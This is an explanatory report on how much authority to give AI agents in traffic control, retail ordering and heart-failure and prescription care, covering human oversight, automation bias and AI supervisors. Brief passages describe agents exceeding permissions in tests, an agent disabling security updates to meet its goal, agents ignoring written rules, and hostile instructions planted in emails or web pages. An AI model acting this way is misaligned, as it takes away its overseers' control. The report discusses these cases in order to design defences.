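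Insulin software is also easier to test, because the effect of a dose shows up in glucose readings within an hour or two and engineers can run a controller on thousands of simulated patients. In 2008 the FDA accepted one simulator of this kind as a substitute for animal tests of closed-loop insulin software. A change in heart medicine may take weeks to show its effect, and checking it may require a blood test.

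To be 95% confident that an agent makes a serious error in fewer than one in 10,000 decisions, testers need about 30,000 independent decisions without such an error. An agent that reviews each patient's medicines once a month would need 2,500 patients to make that many decisions in a year. An insulin controller that recalculates every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so one wearer produces 30,000 in about 104 days. Decisions for one wearer are far from independent, so testers still need many people, but evidence builds up much faster than it does with monthly reviews.

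One important advantage of a general agent is that it can ask questions. If a sensor reads 55 and the patient feels well, an agent could suggest a finger-prick test, while a simple controller would stop the insulin. The agent could also ask why a patient has stopped taking a medicine, which a dosing formula cannot do.

### The ADVOCATE programme

In September 2026, ARPA-H chose the ADVOCATE teams and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of the four-year, $62.7 million programme. It justifies the programme partly by a shortage of specialists, since nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. It estimates that the agents would save $28 billion a year for heart failure if they work.

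Three companies will build competing agents for patients with heart failure. Atman Health plans to combine a voice-based language model with a decision engine built on medical evidence. Tempus AI will add continuous monitoring to its existing patient app, Olivia. Updoc will separate the conversation from the authority to act. Clinicians write a rule system that checks every proposed action against approved protocols before it takes effect. This arrangement resembles the separate limits on a traffic controller, although medical rules are much harder to write than a list of conflicting green lights.

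Stanford University will build a separate supervisory agent to monitor the others once they are in use. It will first pick out unusual cases, then apply fixed rules, and send only some cases to an auditing agent that researches them and explains its conclusions. This saves computing power because the auditing agent uses the most, but a dangerous recommendation that looks ordinary might never reach it. The supervisor could also miss an error if it relied on the same incorrect medical record as the agent it was checking, or if the two used similar models, which was the weakness of the AI chief executive in Anthropic's shop.

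ADVOCATE's manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, expects the supervisory agent to be harder to build than the patient-facing ones, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. The supervisory agent is meant to work for any disease, so that hospitals could later use it to monitor other medical AI.

The planned route to authorisation starts with a narrow purpose because, as Warraich told Fierce Healthcare, the FDA can authorise a technology that improves outcomes for people with heart failure but can't authorise an "AI doctor". ARPA-H planned to drop the less promising teams after a year and start local deployments after two. The companies must apply to the FDA within 24 months of receiving their contracts, or by around September 2028 if the contracts began with the announcement.

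Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will run the deployments. Duke will test the agents across five health systems and at rural sites. Kaiser, which has 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics for the work, plans to begin in shadow mode and then run randomised trials. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. These trials should eventually show whether the agents help patients, but the teams are only beginning to build the agents. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, has warned that autonomous heart care without clear oversight by physicians raises serious safety concerns.

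### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a smaller transfer of authority. Since January 2026, software from the company Doctronic, which uses language models, has processed renewals of existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from starting new prescriptions, changing treatment or handling controlled substances. The state's medical licensing board asked for an immediate suspension in April, but the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) declined because a physician still reviews every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the latest published results, which cover the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with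 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, reports that an outside evaluation has begun. The results measure agreement between physicians and software, so they don't show whether patients' health improved. In later phases, only a sample of renewals will be checked. By October the state was also running pilots with three other companies, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

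## Whether human supervisors catch the errors

Utah relies on physicians to catch Doctronic's mistakes, and road agencies and retailers rely on people in much the same way. A supervisor can prevent harm only if they notice the error, understand it well enough to choose a better action, and have the time to act and the power to overrule the system.

An error gets through if any one of the four conditions fails. If each condition held for 90% of errors, independently of the others, the supervisor would stop only about 66% of them (0.9⁴).

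### The four conditions in each setting

Stock buyers usually have time to correct a mistaken order, since they can often change it until the supplier ships it, and they normally have the authority to cancel it. It is harder for them to notice the mistake. Anyone would question 6,000 napkins for a small café, but an order for 53 units instead of 23 looks ordinary unless the buyer also checks what is already on its way. The excess isn't visible on the shelves until the goods arrive.

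In traffic control, nobody could react in time to two conflicting greens, so the signal monitor handles them automatically. Operators have some minutes to deal with a growing queue, and they can usually put an intersection back on a fixed plan. But they may not know whether a long red on one street is a fault or the controller is holding cars back because the road ahead is full. A trained controller doesn't output reasons for its choices, and a language model's written explanation doesn't prove that its choice was sound.

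A nurse who receives a false alert can meet all four conditions, because examining the patient will often show that the alert is false. Frequent false alerts make this harder. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento, complains in Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* that it's "hard to even tell when it's accurate and when it's not". Patricia Ball Dunlap, a nursing researcher at the University of Minnesota, argues that nurses also find it harder to protect patients if they can't understand why an algorithm flagged them. Someone wearing an automated insulin pump is less able to meet the conditions while asleep, especially if the alarm depends on the same faulty sensor as the pump.

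In all three settings, the hardest errors to notice are the system's failures to act. If the software never places an order, never gives a side street a green light or never sends an alert, a supervisor has nothing on the screen to question. A nurse who reviewed only Sentinel's alerts, for example, would never see the home readings that did not trigger one.

### Too many decisions to approve

Consider a city with 500 intersections, each with a controller that makes a decision every ten seconds, or six times a minute:

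500 × 6 × 60 = 180,000 decisions an hour

If approving a decision took five seconds, the city would need 250 people working without a pause, and every light would respond five seconds late.

A supervisor can instead review only the decisions that the software flags. If it flags one in 10,000, the supervisor receives 18 an hour and has about three minutes for each. If it flags one in 1,000, the supervisor receives 180 an hour and has 20 seconds each time to work out what is happening at an intersection they may not have looked at yet that day.

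But if one decision in 1,000 is wrong and the software flags 90% of the wrong ones, 18 errors an hour still go through unflagged.

Random checks can find some of these errors if they recur. A buyer who checks 20 of the day's 1,000 orders at random has only a 2% chance of catching a single bad order. But if one fault has spoiled 100 of the orders, the buyer has about an 88% chance of checking at least one of them. Sampling therefore works well for finding a repeated fault, such as a supplier's lead time being wrong in the database, but is unlikely to catch a single dangerous dose.

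### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about industrial plants. She observed that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people with the tasks they couldn't automate. The operator's main job becomes watching a process in which almost nothing happens. Research on vigilance had already found that even motivated people can't do this effectively for more than about half an hour. When something does go wrong, it is probably unusual, and the operator has to take over with skills that have faded from lack of use.

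Another of her ironies applies to AI. An organisation often installs software because it can weigh more information than a person, or decide faster. A supervisor then doesn't have time to rework a decision and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. For example, no operator could recalculate the timings for a grid of 16 intersections before the next set is due, although a buyer with a calculator could redo one stock order.

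People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. They may follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. In a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category of cancer risk. Every image came with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

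| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. Almost a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, which should have made the radiologists suspicious. Errors from a system that is nearly always right could be even harder to catch.

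Training in AI use doesn't remove the problem. In a study Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For a randomly chosen half, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. That group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with sound advice. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be no easier to spot. A model can produce information that is "incorrect but highly convincing", according to Penn LDI's *Penn Nursing Leaders Speak Out on AI's Growing Role in Patient Care*.

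Explaining an AI model's predictions may not help supervisors catch its errors. In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 US hospital clinicians used written cases and chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had acute breathing failure. Advice from a deliberately biased AI model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and chance could explain the difference between the two results.

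The evidence on loss of skill is newer and more limited. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI to point out possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall is worrying because the doctors were experienced, but a change in workload or in the mix of patients could account for part of it.

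If skills do fade this quickly, many manual fallbacks are less reliable than they seem. When an insulin pump returns to manual mode, the wearer has to work out corrections that the software normally handles. A buyer who has dealt only with exceptions for two years may have to place every order during an outage. Regular practice without the software would help, although it takes up some of the time the software was meant to save.

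An organisation can measure how well its supervisors catch errors by planting known errors and counting how many they find. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags. A hospital pharmacy could do the same with draft orders, as long as it removed the errors before they took effect. Agreement rates don't measure this ability. Doctronic's reviewers usually agreed with the software, but that doesn't show how often they would stop a dangerous renewal.

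### A classroom test with an ordering agent

Baek and colleagues compared two ways of sharing control with an AI agent. They asked 69 volunteers in a classroom to play an ordering game with three problems based on real sales. In the first arrangement, players received only the standard formula's recommendation and chose the order. In the second, they also received the language model's recommendation and its reasons. In the third, the model placed the orders, and players could send it written guidance every four rounds. Each player was meant to play all three problems, each under a different, randomly assigned arrangement, but some didn't finish, which left 187 games.

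The researchers also ran the formula and the model without any players. The scores use the same scale as their InventoryBench results:

| Who chose the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Person, advised by the formula and the AI | 0.534 |
| AI, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| AI, advised by the formula and guided by a person | 0.464 |
| Formula | 0.376 |

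People who made the final decision with the AI's advice scored 11% higher than the same AI alone, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. When people instead guided the AI periodically, it scored slightly lower than it did without guidance, but that difference could be due to chance.

The changes players made to the AI's recommended orders suggest where the players helped. In one problem, some shipments never arrived and the AI didn't always detect this, so players ordered more than it recommended. In summer they ordered fewer blazers than the AI recommended, and as autumn approached they ordered more. They also tended to depart from its advice just after a jump in sales.

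Players with the final say in the game had nearly everything a supervisor needs. They followed a single product, saw the figures and the AI's reasons, and could change any order. A buyer responsible for 5,000 products has the same formal power but could never give each one that much attention. The result is good evidence for having a person decide a few important orders, but little evidence of how well a person can monitor thousands of routine ones.

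The guidance arrangement is closer to ordinary supervision, but more restricted. Players couldn't cancel an order; they could only write advice at fixed intervals, and the model decided what to do with it. Their poor result may therefore reflect a lack of power or bad timing, not a failure to notice errors. Baek and colleagues add that stronger models, or better ways of turning a person's wishes into actions, could narrow the gap or even reverse it. The game also rewarded average profit, so it didn't test whether people catch a rare and dangerous mistake.

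The gain from human judgement is unusual. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone, though they usually beat people without AI. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Teams tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good advice.

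The classroom results partly fit that pattern. On the blazer problem, 70% of the players who had only the formula's advice scored no higher than the AI. Players with AI advice scored slightly below the better of the person or the AI working alone, although the shortfall could be due to chance. Even on that problem, the researchers estimate that at least 30% of people did better with the AI than either would have done alone. On the problem where the AI helped most, the estimate was at least 60%.

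A business has to know whether a person or the AI system is better at a given kind of decision before it can assume that adding a person will help. A routine order for a product with steady demand is a poor candidate for human review, but an overdue shipment is a good one because a buyer can phone the supplier.

### Nurses and the power to overrule

Outside an experiment, employers might not give people the power to overrule a system. Wells and Park's *AI Comes for Nursing* (2026) examines how AI affects nurses' work, looking closely at three tools, used for scheduling, patient monitoring and record-keeping. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry, published the study in November. According to *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇, the study used eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six US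 states, and a workshop with about 60 nurses. All belonged to the union National Nurses United. Wells and Park acknowledge that a sample this small can't show how common the nurses' experiences are.

The study opens with a fictional nurse whose day combines events from real nurses' accounts. The scheduling software has given her a shift she asked not to work, and for a week she can't find anyone on staff able to override it. During the shift she checks AI-written summaries and orders for mistakes and suggests corrections, which has replaced some of her nursing. A composite character can't show how many hours real nurses spend checking AI output, but the example shows that supervision is work a hospital has to staff.

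HCA Healthcare, the largest US hospital chain, uses the scheduling software, Timpani, in more than 130 hospitals. Nurses in the study said it had assigned six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit severely short of staff. Timpani doesn't monitor or treat patients, but a nurse who is exhausted or has too many patients is less likely to notice another system's mistakes.

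HCA and its nurses disagree about who can overrule Timpani. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), which summarises a *Wired* investigation, reports nurses' claims that some local managers could edit the schedules at first. The nurses say they now have to send problems to a central team in Nashville, which reviews appeals without speaking to them. HCA says that nursing leaders make the final decisions. Both accounts could be true if those leaders work far from the ward.

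HCA says Timpani schedules nurses on an average of 1% of the days they have asked to have off. One nurse in Florida said she requested 50 specific shifts over four months and received different ones more than half the time. These figures measure different things, and a system could do well on days off but badly on preferred shifts.

HCA objected to the study, saying that the opinions of 16 union members can't measure how well the software works and that the software had saved nursing managers a great deal of time. The objection has some merit, but HCA's own evidence is also limited. HCA Healthcare (2025) put the saving at "hundreds of hours" since a 2023 launch at nine sites. If that meant 900 hours in total, each site would have saved roughly one hour per week. An HCA executive later wrote that Timpani had drastically cut the time managers spend on scheduling and reduced the use of expensive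 contract nurses.

Managers at the Cleveland Clinic describe similar relief. They used to collect staffing information by hand from several sources and make phone calls around the clock. They say a tool built with Palantir, the data company that also helped develop Timpani, now puts all the information in one view. These time savings may be real, but a full count would also have to include nurses' hours, since nurses told *Wired* that they spend more time trading shifts and appealing schedules.

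In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, 40% of nurses at facilities that use software to predict patients' outcomes and risks said they couldn't change its scores to reflect their own judgement (Advisory Board, 2024). These nurses may still have been free to ignore the scores. The union was campaigning for an immediate pause on AI in health care, and its members may not be typical of nurses. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, based on a survey of more than 500 US nurses, describes AI so far as mostly an add-on that has left the basics of care largely unchanged.

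The health system Kaiser Permanente answers its critics by saying that AI tools don't make medical decisions there and estimating that its alert system for deteriorating patients saves 500 lives a year, 404 Media reports. A 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* supports a substantial benefit. It compared patients at 19 Kaiser hospitals before and after the system was introduced. After adjustment for other differences, patients who reached the alert threshold were about 16% less likely to die within 30 days when the system was in use.

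Kaiser's arrangement meets the four conditions unusually well. Specially trained nurses in a remote centre review each alert and the patient's record, then contact a rapid-response nurse at the hospital if the case needs attention. The reviewers have time because they aren't also caring for patients, and the system usually gives hours of warning. The study can't separate the software's contribution from that of the extra staff.

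The American Nurses Association wants nurses to have final authority in all care decisions, according to HIT Consultant. This would let nurses overrule the AI, but a nurse who received 200 alerts a shift would still lack the time to examine them, and she might be blamed for whatever she missed.

### A second AI as supervisor

Another AI could do some of the supervising, as researchers plan for the heart-care agents in ADVOCATE. It can read every decision, including decisions to do nothing, and its attention doesn't fade after half an hour. In a hospital, it could also search the full record behind each reading that the first agent dismissed, which no nurse would have time to do.

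How much this helps depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. If an agent gets 1% of its decisions wrong and the supervisor catches 90% of errors of every kind, only 0.1% of decisions remain wrong. But suppose 40% of the errors have a cause that also misleads the supervisor, such as a false entry in the patient's record, and it catches none of those:

Errors left = 0.4% + (10% × 0.6%) = 0.46%

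The supervisor now removes about half of the errors instead of nine-tenths. A test on errors that developers planted at random could miss this weakness, because those errors wouldn't share a cause.

Language models share many mistakes. In a 2025 study of more than 350 models, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors on a question with three wrong options would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them, so using a supervisor model from another company helps less than one might expect.

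Baek and colleagues think people helped the ordering agent because their reasoning was similar to the agent's but not identical. People agreed with the agent often enough to leave good orders alone, but differed enough to catch some bad ones. An AI supervisor needs the same partial independence, and giving it different information is probably a more reliable way to achieve this than using a different model. If the ordering agent relies on the stock database, its supervisor could check the database against the scales under the shelves or a photograph of the storeroom. A supervisor that reads only the database would not detect that a shelf listed as holding 40 units is empty.

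False alarms also limit AI supervisors. A supervisor that monitored the city's 180,000 hourly signal decisions and wrongly flagged 1% of the good ones would produce about 1,800 false flags an hour. One person might be able to handle 18 an hour, but to stay within that limit, the supervisor could wrongly flag no more than one good decision in 10,000. The city could instead let the supervisor block decisions by itself, but then it would also be making operational decisions, and its mistakes could leave drivers waiting at a red light.

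## How much authority to give an agent

Human supervisors miss many errors, and AI supervisors share some of the weaknesses of the agents they check. An organisation therefore has to set an agent's authority on the assumption that supervisors will miss some of the agent's mistakes.

### Comparing an agent with people

A simple comparison uses three quantities:

Expected harm per decision = error rate × share of errors not caught × average harm of an uncaught error

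Suppose a retailer's buyers get 1% of orders wrong and colleagues catch half of those mistakes in time. If an uncaught mistake does 1 unit of harm on average:

People = 1% × 50% × 1 = 0.005

An agent gets only 0.2% of orders wrong. Its supervisors catch just one mistake in ten, because the agent is usually right and they have stopped looking closely:

Agent = 0.2% × 90% × 1 = 0.0018

The agent does about a third as much harm as the buyers. But a buyer's mistake normally affects one shop, while an agent that orders for many shops can make the same mistake at all of them on the same day. If that makes its average uncaught error five times as harmful:

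Agent = 0.2% × 90% × 5 = 0.009

The agent now does almost twice as much harm as the buyers. The agent and the buyers do equal harm when the agent's errors are about 2.8 times as harmful as the buyers' errors.

The retailer could reduce the agent's expected harm without making it more accurate. If supervisors caught half of the agent's errors instead of a tenth, its expected harm would fall to 0.005, the same as the buyers'. A limit that confined each mistake to one or two shops could reduce the harm even more.

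Total harm also depends on the number of decisions. If the buyers order each product once a week and the agent orders daily, the agent's weekly harm is 7 × 0.0018 = 0.0126, even if its errors are no worse than theirs. A wrong daily order is probably smaller than a wrong weekly one, though, so the actual gap between the agent's harm and the buyers' would be narrower.

These figures are invented, and organisations seldom know all three quantities. They can estimate the error rate from old cases, and they can plant errors to see how many the supervisors catch. Average harm is the hardest to estimate because it depends heavily on rare events that may not have happened yet.

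### Errors that strike together

Suppose 100 hospitals each have a buyer with a 1% chance in any month of letting a critical drug run out. If the buyers' mistakes are independent, an average of one hospital runs out each month, and it can usually borrow from a neighbour. Ten or more would run out in the same month less than once in ten million months.

Now suppose all 100 hospitals use the same agent, which has a 0.2% chance each month of an error that leaves them all short of the drug. The average falls from one shortage a month to 0.2. But all 100 shortages happen together, about once every 42 years, so no hospital has any of the drug to lend.

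Human mistakes can also cluster. Buyers at many hospitals may read the same shortage warning and all order too much. Mistakes are more likely to cluster when hospitals share an agent, because they all depend on the same model, settings and data.

The hospitals could reduce this risk and still use the agent. They could install each update at ten sites before the other 90, although this wouldn't help if the fault were in a database they all shared. They could also keep an emergency reserve that the agent cannot count as ordinary stock.

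### Irreversible harm

Judging an agent by its average results means assuming that later gains can make up for a loss. Suppose an agent earns a small company $10,000 a week but has a 0.5% chance each week of making a mistake that destroys the company, which is worth $1 million. The expected loss is $5,000 a week, so the agent is profitable on average. But the company has about a 41% chance of closing within two years, which would end the weekly gains.

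This problem is worse in medicine because the gains and losses often fall on different people. For example, a patient who dies from an overdose doesn't benefit from the time the agent saved for others.

Recoverable mistakes can be judged by their average harm, with a separate limit on how often permanent harm may occur. This is more practical than refusing every irreversible risk, since leaving a decision to people can also lead to deaths. When evidence is limited, there is good reason to start by giving the agent decisions that people can reverse, so that if the estimated error rate is wrong, the organisation can find out before the damage is permanent.

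### The dispute over full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that some kinds of authority are too dangerous to give to any agent. It grades agents by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it picks tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides how many steps to take. Up to this point, developers still determine which functions exist. At the fifth and highest level, the model writes and runs new code, so it can act in ways that no developer provided for.

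Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk grows as people give up control to an agent. People write safety limits for the actions they foresee, so an agent that can create new processes may act outside those limits or find a way around them. Steps that are harmless individually may also combine into something dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues accept that some benefits, such as convenience and efficiency, can grow as well, but they find no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer systems that leave people some control.

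They support this with a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

Mitchell and colleagues explain how harm could arise, but they can't show how often it would because they base their analysis on research, product descriptions and news reports, not on accident rates.

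Supporters of more autonomy can reply that people make mistakes too and that waiting for their approval can be deadly. Suppose software recommends an urgent treatment for 1,000 patients and is wrong about ten of them. Doctors who approve each treatment catch five of the mistakes, but the wait harms about ten of the other 990 patients. If the harms are equally serious, requiring approval harms about twice as many patients as it protects.

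Reducing delay is also part of the case for Utah's prescription pilot. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists cost and shortages of health-care providers among the obstacles to getting a renewal. One of Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that its software almost always completes the process in under 30 minutes.

Bounded autonomy has also worked well in some narrow jobs. An implanted defibrillator has to act without waiting for a doctor, and automated insulin delivery improves glucose control without anyone approving each dose.

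None of these examples contradicts Mitchell and colleagues, because the devices don't write their own code. A traffic controller that picks from eight pairs of phases isn't fully autonomous by their definition, even if nobody is watching it. So both sides could accept most of the systems now in use for traffic signals, stock ordering and patient care.

Agents that write code for a limited purpose are hard to classify. Mitchell and colleagues object to code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", but their scale puts any model that creates and runs new code at the highest level. For example, a purchasing agent might write a forecasting program inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and be able to place orders only through a separate tool with a spending cap. That agent would be fully autonomous on their scale, but arguably not under the narrower wording of their objection.

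Their objection is much stronger when the agent's code can reach a payment system, an insulin pump or the agent's own limits. There is little reason to allow such access in any of the three settings. A traffic controller gains nothing from inventing a new combination of green lights, and a purchasing agent can forecast demand without being able to edit its spending cap.

Government security agencies are more cautious about today's agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the planned ADVOCATE agents that change heart medicines. The guidance mainly concerns agents built on language models, so it wouldn't rule out insulin controllers.

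The agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security methods and standards mature. That is sensible advice for paperwork, where a slower process mostly costs money, but it is harder to apply where a slower process also harms patients, and the agencies don't try to estimate that harm.

### Limits the agent can't change

An instruction to an agent is different from an authority limit because the agent can break the instruction. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who had worked on the risks of AI agents. One worried that an agent could violate its written rules, so that its constraints were "not really constraints". A purchasing agent told never to spend more than $5,000 may still try to, but the attempt will fail if the payment system rejects anything above that amount.

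The first practical limit is to give the agent only the permissions its job requires. A purchasing agent needs to read stock records and order from approved suppliers, but not to add suppliers, change their bank details or edit contracts.

The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the danger of broad access with an imaginary purchasing agent that can use finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker gains control of a minor tool that the agent uses, then exploits the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions. The organisation had checked permissions only when it installed the agent. The directorate recommends checking them again at each request and issuing credentials that expire when the task is finished.

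Narrow permissions can also limit the damage from a badly chosen goal. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent told to keep a computer system running as much as possible turns off security updates to avoid restarts. It couldn't do this without permission to change the update settings.

Emails, web pages and other data can contain hostile instructions, and an agent that follows them may misuse its access. Frontier agents have also exceeded their permissions in tests, which is another reason to enforce limits outside the model.

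Spending caps have to cover totals as well as single actions. An agent with a $500 limit per order can still spend $100,000 by placing 200 orders. A daily cap of $5,000 per shop would prevent that at any one shop, but a shared error at 100 shops could still cost $500,000 in a day. The retailer therefore needs a third cap on total spending across all its shops. Drug doses similarly need limits on each dose and on the total over several hours.

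Caps only prevent too much action. An agent that orders nothing, or gives no insulin, stays below any maximum. The organisation also needs a lower limit, such as an alert when stock on hand plus stock on order falls below a week's use.

Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which of its actions need approval. The agencies want them to make this choice based on an action's impact, likelihood and reversibility. This would avoid a weakness of arrangements like DashMart's, in which the software picks out the doubtful orders for people to review. A retailer could instead require approval for every order above a set value or from a new supplier.

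Logs help people find out what went wrong only if they contain the right information. For a stock order, the log should include the stock figure the agent used, its demand estimate, the order it sent and the supplier's confirmation. The agencies recommend running agents in environments where they cannot write to the logs, so that a faulty or compromised agent can't alter the evidence. They also warn that agents can produce huge, repetitive logs in which the important entries are hard to find.

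Finally, people need a way to undo mistakes. Some of the developers Lee and colleagues interviewed had made all of their agents' actions reversible, but others pointed out that this isn't always possible. A short delay before an action can help, though it could kill a patient who needs defibrillation. If deliveries take three days, a retailer could hold each order for an hour with little harm, which would give a buyer or a checking program time to cancel it.

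### Carrying limits over from traffic signals

Hospitals and supply chains can copy some of the protections around traffic signals:

| | Traffic signals | Hospitals | Supply chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | A complete list of conflicting greens | Maximum doses and known drug interactions, but never a complete list of dangers | Spending caps and approved suppliers, though a cap can block an order that is needed |
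| Independent check | A monitor reads the lamp circuits | A second sensor, a blood test or an examination | A shelf count or the supplier's delivery record |
| Fallback | Fixed timing, then flashing lights | A simpler treatment plan that suits the patient | The standard ordering formula or the usual order |

Enforcing limits outside the agent carries over best to other uses. An insulin pump can enforce a maximum dose and a payment system can enforce a spending cap, whatever software made the request. Independent checks carry over less easily because they often need extra equipment or a person's time.

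The advice least suited to these settings is the Australian Signals Directorate's recommendation that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people by default. That suits an agent filing documents, but a patient may need treatment before anyone answers, and a stock agent that stops on a Friday evening may place no orders until Monday. For such cases, the directorate also suggests a more useful approach, keeping some functions running when others fail.

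For stock, an organisation can calculate how long it has to take over:

Time to take over = days of stock left − lead time

A pharmacy with a 12-day supply of an antibiotic and a five-day lead time has seven days to place an order. If the agent fails and nobody notices for nine days, the pharmacy will have none for two days. A daily check that the agent is running would leave plenty of time to order. For an insulin pump, the equivalent period is a few hours, so the fallback has to start automatically and the alarm has to wake the wearer.

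### Introducing an agent in stages

An organisation can learn a lot about an agent before giving it any authority. The cheapest way is to run the agent on old data and compare its choices with what people did. The organisation can test thousands of cases this way and deliberately add rare ones, such as a supplier failure or an unusual reaction to a drug.

Old records only show the results of decisions that people made. If a shop sold all 30 units it had, replaying its records can't show how many it would have sold if the agent had ordered 50. Similarly, a patient's record doesn't show what would have happened on a different dose. If the records are public, a language model may also have been trained on them, which would make its results look better than they should.

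Shadow mode can reveal late readings, missing records and slow responses that don't appear in a tidy historical dataset. It also gives a realistic count of the alerts or orders that staff would have to review. However, it can't show whether staff would catch the agent's mistakes once they relied on it.

A small live trial can help a company begin to decide how much authority to give an agent. A retailer might first let the agent manage products that are cheap, don't spoil and are easy to replace, while keeping similar products on the old system for comparison. The trial can measure profits, shortages and staff workload, but it will probably miss rare failures.

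Some problems appear only when many sites use an agent. One hospital's larger orders may not affect a supplier, but the same increase at 100 hospitals could empty its warehouse. Expanding from five sites to 20 and then to 100 gives people a chance to notice such problems along the way. Keeping a few sites on the old system would also provide a comparison and help staff practise using the fallback.

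Utah's prescription pilot follows a similar plan, which Healthesystems describes in three phases. In the first, physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. In the second, they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. The third relies on a monthly review.

These are small numbers for finding rare errors. If reviewers found no serious errors among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. If they found none among all 1,250, it could be as high as about 0.24%. Adam Oskowitz of Doctronic told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. At a rate of 0.24%, 20,000 patients would experience about 48 serious errors.

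How the state defines the count also matters. Fortune reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, while Healthesystems described 250 patients in total. If the second is right, the more than 190 permitted drugs would average fewer than two patients each, and a less common drug might reach the second phase untested.

Before a live trial starts, the organisation should write down what would make it stop the trial. One preventable death or severe injury should normally be enough for a pause and an investigation. For minor mistakes, the threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose a team expects mistakes in four of 200 trial orders (2%) and decides to stop the trial at nine mistakes. If the true rate is 2%, the chance of stopping unnecessarily is about 2%. If the true rate is 6%, the chance of stopping is about 85%. A lower threshold would catch more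 bad agents but also stop more good ones.

The thresholds should also cover failures to act, such as missed alerts and orders that never went out. Stopping doesn't have to mean turning everything off. A hospital might go from supervision back to approval if it has enough staff to approve each action. A large retailer would probably have to go back to its ordering formula. The agent should go back to the earlier stages when it gets a new model or tool.

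People also have to agree in advance on who can order a stop. According to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026), the clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah said the pilot had blindsided them, and the state refused their request to suspend it.

### Unapproved agents in hospitals

Many hospitals don't yet control which AI tools their staff use. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 US health security and AI officials, 72% of whom said that people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. Agents were in production at 28% of organisations, and another 44% were piloting or testing them.

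The survey's 72% figure is good evidence that unapproved AI use is common, but weak evidence of how dangerous it is. The figure is a share of officials, not of tools, and it includes AI tools that can't act by themselves. A hospital where one doctor uses an unapproved chatbot could count the same as one where an unapproved agent edits patient records. The survey's sponsor, Imprivata, also benefits if hospitals worry about unapproved AI, because it sells products that control access to computer systems.

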